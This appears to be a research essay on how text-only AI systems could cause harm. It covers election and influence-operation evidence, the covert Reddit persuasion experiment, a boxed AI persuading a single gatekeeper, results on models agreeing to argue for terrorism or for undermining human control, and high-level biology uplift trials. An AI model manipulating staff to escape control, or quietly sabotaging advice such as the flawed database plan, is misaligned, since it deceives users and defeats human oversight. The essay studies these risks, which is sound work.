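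Tadepalli argues that the spending had little effect. Campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements were not very effective, and the party that paid for most of them lost badly. He reasons that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

The polling argument is weak. An advertisement that changed minds in September would already have affected the October polls, so it need not produce a late swing. Polls also go wrong for reasons unrelated to advertising, such as misjudging who will vote. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Most importantly, an AI-generated advertisement is a short video that people made with software. It cannot answer a viewer's objections or supply facts for fifteen minutes, so its failure is weak evidence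 about chatbots that can do both.

Text messages are a better test because campaigns used them to hold conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that campaigns load with approved material and that can hold thousands of conversations in a day. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI", used them in the hope of helping voters feel heard. Campaigns used the chatbots not only to persuade voters but also to record what they cared about. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that campaigns use this information to shape later messages. People in the political texting business disagreed about whether AI would transform a medium that many voters find annoying.

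According to Tadepalli, who cites the CBS News report, one campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 people targeted, that means about 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Without a reply rate for similar messages from human volunteers, we can't tell how much, if at all, using AI reduced the number of replies.

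The reply rate puts a low ceiling on the average effect all the same. As an illustration, suppose that everyone who replied moved by 13.9 points, the average effect of the AI models in two of the laboratory experiments, and that nobody else moved at all:

0.017 × 13.9 ≈ 0.24 points

That is the average over all the voters targeted, and it is a high estimate because the laboratory figure comes from policy questions, on which opinions shift easily. Using the 3.9 points by which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters towards Kamala Harris instead lowers the average to about 0.07. The election could not have revealed an effect of either size, because a four-point polling error would hide it. The calculation therefore supports Tadepalli's conclusion about elections better than the election result does.

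### Influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than most campaigns and no need to protect a brand. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on operations that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations, and Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that run it. Many of the operators were getting no replies from anyone else, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

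On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention.

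An official denial shows that a claim reached people officials cared about, but not that those people believed it. It still counts against Tadepalli's description of such operations as ineffective, which rests largely on the 2024 report. The Iranian case also shows how an operation can get around the shortage of attention. The comments had to win over strangers one at a time and failed, but only a few editors had to accept the articles for them to reach those editors' existing readers.

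In both campaigns, deception was essential to the harm. The text-only interface offered little protection against it, because the operators did what the model could not do. They opened the office, hired the staff, and could copy ChatGPT's output wherever they wanted.

### The covert test on Reddit

The most striking evidence of AI persuasion outside the laboratory comes from an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted there using undisclosed AI accounts, an experiment they should not have run. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes 1,532 of the comments that became public, from 1,515 discussions.

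The researchers did not ask the people they were arguing with for consent, and they used accounts with false identities. Linch lists AIs that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after the forum's moderators made it public in 2025.

Linch reports that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing people's minds. Contractors for OpenAI had earlier rated arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, and placed it at around the 78th percentile. Linch thinks live use revealed ability that OpenAI's test had missed. The comparison is rough because the contractors were grading essays, while the forum's users were responding to replies. A percentile also depends on who else is ranked, and many forum commenters put in little effort.

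False identities probably account for some of the difference. A reader can examine an argument about sentencing policy but can't check whether a stranger has really survived a rape, will usually think it indecent to ask, and so accepts the claim on trust. This is manipulation by deception, which laboratory researchers do not normally let their models use on participants. Linch argues that the Zurich test is more realistic than ethical experiments because anyone using AI for a serious crime or a seizure of power would also lie.

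The test is compatible with Kalla's trial. Everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has asked to hear opposing arguments and is waiting to read them, so the AI already had the attention that the covert chatbot had to wait for. The AI did well there, as it did in the laboratory.

### How persuasive is AI really?

Sam Altman predicted in October 2023 that AI would become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached superhuman general intelligence. Three years later Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimated with moderate uncertainty that AI's persuasive ability was between that of the median person and that of the median professional. He defines persuasion very broadly, including building relationships, holding the public's attention and inventing ideologies, as well as winning an argument with one person. Experiments alone would have led him to a higher estimate,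 but he gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had in the world.

Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that persuasion is easier in experiments because participants volunteer their attention and the AI can write long, coherent paragraphs to people who treat it as a trustworthy source. He adds that willing participants probably do not hold their beliefs very strongly. This last point fits the evidence poorly, because participants who firmly disagreed at the outset were not obviously harder to persuade.

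The opposing view is that laboratory results understate what AI can do, because researchers test older models under ethical limits. The Zurich test is the best evidence for this view.

The disagreement is partly about what "ability" should mean. A persuader that wins nearly every debate but can't get anyone to debate it has little influence on an election, and Linch's broad definition counts that as a lack of ability. The narrower meaning, how well it persuades people who do engage, is the relevant one for a gatekeeper, who has to read the oracle's answers. In this respect the gatekeeper is much more like Kalla's overt group and the users of r/ChangeMyView than like a voter who deletes a text message.

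### One reader in a thousand

The average effect on a population is the right measure for an election, because votes add up, but a system that needs only one person's help has to persuade only its most persuadable reader.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people read a system's answers and each independently has a 0.1% chance of yielding to a harmful request. The chance that nobody yields is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 63%. Nobody has measured the real probability for a serious request, and it may be far lower.

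Experiments that measure average effects would not reveal a risk of this size. If the groups were equal in size, Kalla's covert group would have contained about one such person. Even if that person had switched from a firm no to a firm yes, the group's average on the yes-or-no question would have moved by only 0.1 percentage points.

Requiring two people to agree changes the figures greatly, but it matters how the rule chooses them:

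| What the system needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One given reader | 1 in 1,000 |
| Any one of 1,000 readers | 63% |
| Two given readers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any two of 1,000 readers | 26% |

The one-in-a-million figure applies when a laboratory names two gatekeepers in advance. If any two of its thousand employees can approve a release, requiring the second approval adds very little protection, because the system can keep looking until it finds another willing person.

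The figures also assume independence, which fails if the two gatekeepers have similar weaknesses. If the second would yield in 10% of the cases where the first did, the chance of both yielding would be one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than with independent gatekeepers. Among many readers, similarity instead lowers the chance of at least one success. If the same approach tends to work on everyone or on nobody, the successes cluster, and that chance falls below 63%.

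This is why the reassuring evidence from the midterms applies poorly to a boxed system. A reply rate of 1.7% is disappointing for a candidate who needs half the voters, but it would be enough for a system that could write to 100,000 people and needed one of them to do it a favour, provided that the person who replied had something useful to give. Most people don't, and a voter in West Virginia can't open a laboratory's network. Limiting how many people both read a system's output and have that kind of access therefore reduces the risk without making anyone harder to persuade.

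### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Developers have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the gravest risks of AI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company tests models for severe dangers before release. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior and use, and by investigating misuse. The rules include a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and the investigations include its reports on influence operations.

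Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a level for "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines capabilities that call for extra precautions. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, potentially causing severe harm on a large scale. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are part of the same effort to measure manipulation in particular settings.

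The European Union published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks. The Code's description of harmful manipulation includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

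The mention of decision-makers matters because the gatekeeper is a decision-maker. OpenAI's approach makes sense if campaigns and propagandists are the main danger, and the field evidence gives it some support. But rules about use are aimed at users who break them, so they don't address a model that manipulates one of the company's own staff. Google DeepMind's definition also describes misuse by people, and its emphasis on large-scale harm could lead testers to measure average effects on large groups when the weak point is a single engineer.

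### Which models will try to persuade

A model's skill at persuasion matters only if it tries to persuade. FAR.AI, a research organisation in California, built the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval to measure how often models try to persuade a user of a statement when instructed to. The statements range from harmless opinions, such as that cake is better than pie, to encouragement of terrorism. The test does not measure whether the attempts would convince anyone, which researchers could not ethically find out for the worst topics.

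The test exposed a gap in safety training. Leading models refused virtually every direct request for help with a crime, but many of them complied when told to persuade another person to commit it. In August 2025, even the most cautious model FAR.AI tested tried to persuade in about a quarter of the unambiguously harmful cases.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in February 2026 on models that have since been superseded. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics in fewer than 10% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions omitted two sentences, one of which presented the conversation as research, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time. It attempted persuasion in about 90% of cases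 when set to a low level of reasoning before answering and about 25% when set to a high level, while the other two models stayed near zero at both settings.

Kowal and colleagues conclude that companies can train models to refuse such requests, but that the results vary from one release to the next. Costello and colleagues saw a similar difference between models when they asked for arguments for conspiracy theories, which GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to give.

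Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also found that the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier ones, but it found no evidence that the model was better at manipulating. Kowal and colleagues dispute how reassuring this is, because the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, and the test involved so few observations that a real increase could not be distinguished from chance. They think the model had most likely become more persuasive as well as more willing to manipulate. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, and a larger test could settle the question.

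FAR.AI's test included the topic of undermining human control of AI, which is close to what a boxed system would need from its gatekeeper. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for this, or for conspiracy theories, only 15% to 20% of the time, and earlier models had hardly ever refused. The models were always instructed to argue, so the results show what a person could get them to argue for, but not whether they would do it unasked.

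## Answers followed without argument: biased writing assistants and everyday advice

Autocomplete tools finish people's sentences, and hardly anyone thinks of using one as a debate. If such a tool can still change its users' beliefs, being good at resisting arguments offers them little protection, because they don't notice they are being influenced.

### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the early large language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text when they stopped typing for about a second and a half. They could accept its suggestion word by word with the tab key, ignore it or ask for another. Hidden instructions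 made the suggestions favour social media in one group and criticise it in the other.

People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. Some may have accepted ready-made text to finish sooner. Haste explains some of the slant in the essays, since the fastest writers leaned furthest towards the assistant's side, but people who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned towards it. Opinions in a later survey also shifted, by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations for the two assistants. After using the assistant that favoured social media, 45% of people said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

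Only 10% of the people who already agreed with the assistant recognised that its suggestions were one-sided. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% did, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

The 2023 experiment covered a single, fairly mild topic and asked people about their earlier opinions only after they had written. A study that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and others published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 addressed both weaknesses. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. In the second, the researchers recorded the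 opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side in both experiments.

In the first, the shift was nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or a little under 12.5 points on a 100-point scale. Chatbots produce shifts of roughly the same size when they openly debate people, although the issues and questions differ.

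Differences in study design may explain why this result differs from that of Kalla's trial, in which a chatbot that covertly argued about economic policy for eight weeks had almost no effect. Everyone in the writing experiments had to write about the issue, and the researchers asked for their opinions in the same session. Kalla's chatbot could argue its case only when the subject came up. Nobody has yet measured whether the effect of a writing assistant lasts for weeks.

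In the first 2026 experiment, one group had no autocomplete and instead read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. Their opinions shifted less than those of participants who saw the suggestions, so new information cannot fully explain the effect. Dolan reports that opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. Those users chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group to begin with, but it seems that merely reading suggestions can change opinions.

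### From a suggestion to an opinion

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions. Writers normally begin by asking themselves what they think. Once the assistant made a suggestion, these writers asked whether they agreed with it, which is a much easier test for an idea to pass. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Writers then often added examples from their own lives, which made the assistant's point feel like their own.

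People writing with the assistant felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked, but they did not choose which ideas it offered. Even those who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal to it, and so spent part of their essay on a subject the assistant had introduced.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When people saw at least one suggestion about a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high. Part of this association must come from people's writing shaping the suggestions, because the assistant continued what they had already begun to write. The random assignment gives firmer evidence that the assistant influenced which topics people covered. People given the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those given the favourable one wrote more about worldwide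 connections.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments cannot establish why users' opinions shift toward the assistant's bias. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, or infer their views from it. The assistant's points may also come to mind more easily afterwards.

These experiments are consistent with the claim that a text-only system does harm only through persuasion. Words on a screen changed what people believed, which counts as persuasion here, though it was closer to manipulation than to honest argument because few people noticed. But the experiments undermine the idea that a stubborn gatekeeper is a safeguard, since these writers did not feel pushed.

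Strong political loyalties may not protect people much from a biased model's influence. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats who interacted with a conservative-leaning model became more supportive of conservative positions than Democrats who interacted with a neutral one.

In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither group shifted any less. Orchinik and Rand's one-paragraph lesson, by contrast, had roughly halved the effect of a chatbot that argued openly, possibly because a warned reader can discount an opponent's claims, whereas a writer who has built a personal example around a suggestion would have to discount their own essay. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI so that he knows the original idea was his, according to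 Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

### Reasons that nobody asked for

Chatbots usually explain their answers, whether or not the user wanted to be convinced. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions people had posted on Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. Another model searched the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. When the chatbots were not told to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts.

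The total is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts a chatbot as persuading whenever it gives a reason for its answer. The most common technique was "logical appeal", found in 68.9% of the chatbots' replies, and encouragement also counted as a technique. Burtell and Woodside's definition has the same weakness, since it treats every change in a user's beliefs as persuasion. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades anyone. Models also simulated the users in their study.

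The comparison with humans is more useful because the same list of techniques applies to both. Only 22.6% of the human comments contained a logical appeal, a third of the chatbots' rate, though longer replies have more room for one. When the researchers told the chatbots to be persuasive, the share of replies using techniques that encourage users to reflect for themselves fell from about 21% to 3.7%. Everyday answers therefore differ from deliberate attempts to persuade, even if both give many reasons.

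People also tend not to challenge those reasons. In experiments that Tomaino published with S. Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, participants argued back less if they believed their partner was an AI. Tomaino thinks they changed their minds more because they raised fewer objections.

His participants were discussing matters of taste, and the pattern may not hold for disputed facts. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that the conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised the AI as an AI. But objections can expose mistakes as well as protect opinions. Someone who asks "why that step first?" may expose a mistake, and a reader who sees no point in arguing with a machine is less likely to ask.

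### Advice that people act on

Most users who ask a chatbot what to do have no opposing view for it to overcome. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

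That figure is self-reported, and 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed advice from their chat about hobbies. Some of the advice must have been easy to follow or close to what people already intended to do. The researchers had told everyone to treat the advice with caution, but evidently most people used it anyway.

Trusting an adviser does not always change what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People may already have known what they wanted to give, whereas someone who asks how to do an unfamiliar task has no such preference.

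### A plan with a hidden flaw

Suppose the manager of a small museum has to move its collection records from an old database to a new one. The manager is not a programmer and asks a chatbot for a plan.

1. The manager decides to ask the chatbot, which has been useful for months.
2. The chatbot replies with a plan: export the records, load them into the new database, confirm that both databases contain the same number of records, then delete the old one.
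3. The manager reads the plan and finds every step sensible.
4. The manager carries out the first two steps and compares the totals. They match.
5. The manager deletes the old database.

The export had cut off every description after 255 characters. No record was missing, so the totals matched, but the longest descriptions had lost most of their text. Some of them were the only evidence of where an object came from.

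It is hard to identify a step at which the chatbot persuaded the manager. The most likely is the third, because the manager came to believe that the plan would work. But the manager would have accepted advice to keep the old database for a year just as readily, so this looks like acting on trust, as the pharmacist did with the bare number. Whether the flaw was an honest mistake or sabotage also made no difference, since the manager would have seen the same four sensible steps.

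### Trust as slow persuasion

A defender of the old argument can reply that the persuasion happened earlier. On this view, months of good written answers persuaded the manager to rely on the chatbot, and the manager followed the flawed plan because of that reliance.

Trust can grow in this way, sometimes within minutes. Two of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they came to trust the assistant as they wrote. One read the suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, then began accepting them without reading to the end.

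The opposing view is that people already trust the system when they start using it, so it doesn't have to earn their trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a good record matters. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, which was one of the questions the student was least sure about, it always disagreed with the student.

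| Model's record on the first four questions | Students who adopted its fifth answer, when told the correct answers as they went | Students who adopted it, when told nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The model's record made a large difference when students learned the correct answers after each conversation. Without this feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row did as well as one that had been right four times. Students' trust was high from the first conversation and fell when they saw evidence of mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and let the model earn their trust.

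The model argued its case in all these conversations, so the figures combine the effects of trust and persuasion. A further experiment with 420 students separated the two. This time, the last question was one the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the model always backed the wrong answer. Some students discussed the question with the model, while others saw only a line stating the supposedly correct answer, with no reason given. Of the students who had a conversation, 42% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the line. A formula from the first experiment implies that about 2.5% of students that confident would have switched by chance.

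Argument therefore added a great deal, but a minority of people gave up an answer they were nearly certain of because a machine contradicted them. Verdicts without argument had a stronger effect on a vaguer task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's verdict. When it differed from theirs, they changed their answer about 33% of the time.

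The participants were answering quiz questions or judging faces and had little to lose by switching, so these percentages would not carry over to a museum's records. But they show that some people follow an AI they have just encountered, even when it gives no reasons. Jones and colleagues open their paper with a version of the old argument, in which an unreliable or misaligned system can do harm only by persuading people to believe its answers or follow its recommendations. Their own result for answers given without reasons fits that claim only if "persuading" includes giving such answers.

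The defender can still say that the students had learned to trust chatbots in general from using other models. That is probably true, but it makes the argument less reassuring. If people trust a new system because of their experience with others, it can do harm without any skill at persuasion or a single good answer of its own. It seems most reasonable to count trust as persuasion when the system's own earlier answers created it, and as habit when the reader already had it. The museum manager's trust was probably a mix of both.

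### Checking the answer and being able to undo it

The two explanations call for different precautions before a dangerous answer arrives. If a system might build trust in order to exploit it, designers can erase its memory after each question, which makes it harder for the system to plan a long run of good answers followed by a bad one. Erasing its memory doesn't reduce the trust readers had before they used the system, and they still remember its good answers.

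When the flawed plan arrives, the explanations no longer matter. Even if the manager had been trained to spot manipulation, they would have found none in the plan. A more sceptical person might have asked the chatbot whether the plan was safe, but if the chatbot didn't know about the 255-character limit, it would probably have said yes.

The manager needed a check that did not depend on the chatbot, because a reader who lets the system choose the test is still relying on the system. Comparing a sample of the new records with the old ones would have been enough. If the export had damaged 5% of them, the chance that 10 records picked at random would all look fine is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 50 records, it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The plan did include a check, but it only counted the records and ignored what was in them.

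Keeping the old database would have protected the museum even if nobody had thought of a good test, as long as someone noticed the missing text before the museum deleted that database. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 advice to prefer checkable questions and reversible answers therefore suits this case much better than training readers to resist persuasion.

Both precautions have drawbacks. Checking every step of a plan can take as long as writing one, and people often ask a chatbot because they cannot judge the answer themselves. Jones and colleagues point out that outside evidence about advice often comes late, has several possible causes or never comes. Someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice cannot compare the result with the career they gave up.

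People seem to trust advice even on decisions that are hard to reverse. Luettgau and colleagues had a model rate the advice in their trial by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. Participants were about as likely to report following the high-stakes advice as the low-stakes advice.

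## Answers that are dangerous in themselves: biology and cryptography

The museum manager lost records because the chatbot's plan was wrong, but a correct plan is dangerous when the reader wants to hurt people. The system does not have to persuade such a reader, only give them the right answer. The reader may have to persuade the system to provide it.

How much danger such an answer adds depends on what the reader could have found without it. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI's help than with ordinary resources such as web search. Researchers have measured it most carefully in biology, because developers and governments fear that chatbots could help people with little training make biological weapons.

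### Plans on paper

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 100 people. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned some people in each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. GPT-4 had no tools, so the trial tested text alone.

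Experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, which may partly explain why they gained more. OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. It also noted that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and nobody in the trial had to make anything.

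Newer models helped much more on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight tests, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices worked either with several leading models from 2025 or with the internet and no AI. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate because it uses a ratio of odds.

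Novices with AI also outscored internet-only experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The best model working alone outscored novices with AI on most tests, so some novices would have scored higher by copying its answer.

A good score on test questions does not guarantee a workable plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes an Amazon-led study in which non-experts planned hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some planned with a model from the start, some without one, and some wrote a plan without a model and revised it with one the next day. Experts then judged the plans without knowing which group had written them. Instructions in the AI-assisted plans sometimes matched what an expert teacher would give, but the study confirmed a meaningful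 improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of practical work, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless kind that researchers use in gene therapy.

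The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers about biology. Participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical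 task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people, had no effect or more than doubled their chance of success.

The main comparison is weak evidence because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result makes a dramatic benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

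The set-up also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory stocked with the right materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, since both the models and people's skill at using them keep improving.

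### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a researcher's reflections on a laboratory trial, published by the research organisation METR (2026). But novices in that trial who could consult o3 and its rivals did little better at lab work than those who could not.

Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually gain by doing a job or watching someone else do it. Keeping cells free of contamination is hard to learn from text, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices also ask worse questions than the specialists who write test questions, and are less able to recognise a bad answer. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

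The models' mistakes mattered too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. They focused on a task in which people had to choose materials and a method, which they could do on a computer, before doing the rest by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones.

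| Stage of the task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

The success rate in the practical work was 21% if 56 people were ready for it, but 41% if only 29 were. In the second case, lack of practical skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. Those 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so correct advice would not necessarily have raised everyone else to the same success rate.

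Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through producing a live disease-causing virus. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. The null result from 2025 is therefore poor evidence about what a trained person could do with a model today. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from long laboratory experience that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on people's inexperience to prevent the misuse of biology.

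A simplified calculation shows how a large gain on paper can almost vanish in a laboratory trial. Suppose that 20% of novices can find a workable plan on the internet and 80% can get one with AI, but that only 5% of people with a workable plan can carry it out:

without AI: 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%

with AI: 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%

In two groups of 75 people each, the expected number of successes would be 0.75 without the answers and 3 with them, a difference that chance could easily hide. If 10,000 people tried, the expected numbers would be 100 and 400. The practical work would stop most people in both cases, but the answers would quadruple the number who succeeded.

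Success in a laboratory is also several steps away from an outbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a larger effect, with AI making novices five times as successful. That estimate is a judgement, and many of the same forecasters had overestimated how well the novices would do in 2025.

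### What developers did about biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. Zhang and colleagues report that the company's own trials contributed to the decision, because novices who had the model's help made notably better plans for acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require this level, though it had not established that it was. The safeguards included filters that check conversations for help with such weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model.

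It is unclear how well safeguards of this kind worked in 2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a test of whether the models would refuse. Many of the questions also had legitimate uses, so the figure does not show how the models would have treated someone who openly asked for a weapon. It does suggest that a filter for obvious malice would let through a good deal of useful knowledge.

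Developers now publish many of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs planned significantly better with AI than with the internet alone, though graders considered none of the plans fully viable. This result is stronger than OpenAI's from 2024, and it concerns people who already have some of the practical skill that novices lack.

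Before releasing its model Beam, the AI company Reflection tested whether Beam would give a novice more help in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus than Kimi K3, a rival model from the Chinese company Moonshot, would (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The trial was small and its result was not statistically significant. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, although Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

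A company deciding whether its release would make things worse can reasonably compare the new model with an existing one. But if every developer does this, each release can be only slightly more helpful than the last while the total help available keeps growing. Comparing each model with the internet alone would reveal that growth.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

In cryptography, an answer can supply almost everything an attack needs. Encryption keeps a message secret because a computer would take impractically long to recover it without the key. A much faster method would be mathematical and might fit into a short program. Anyone with the method and enough computing power could use it, without rare materials or manual skill.

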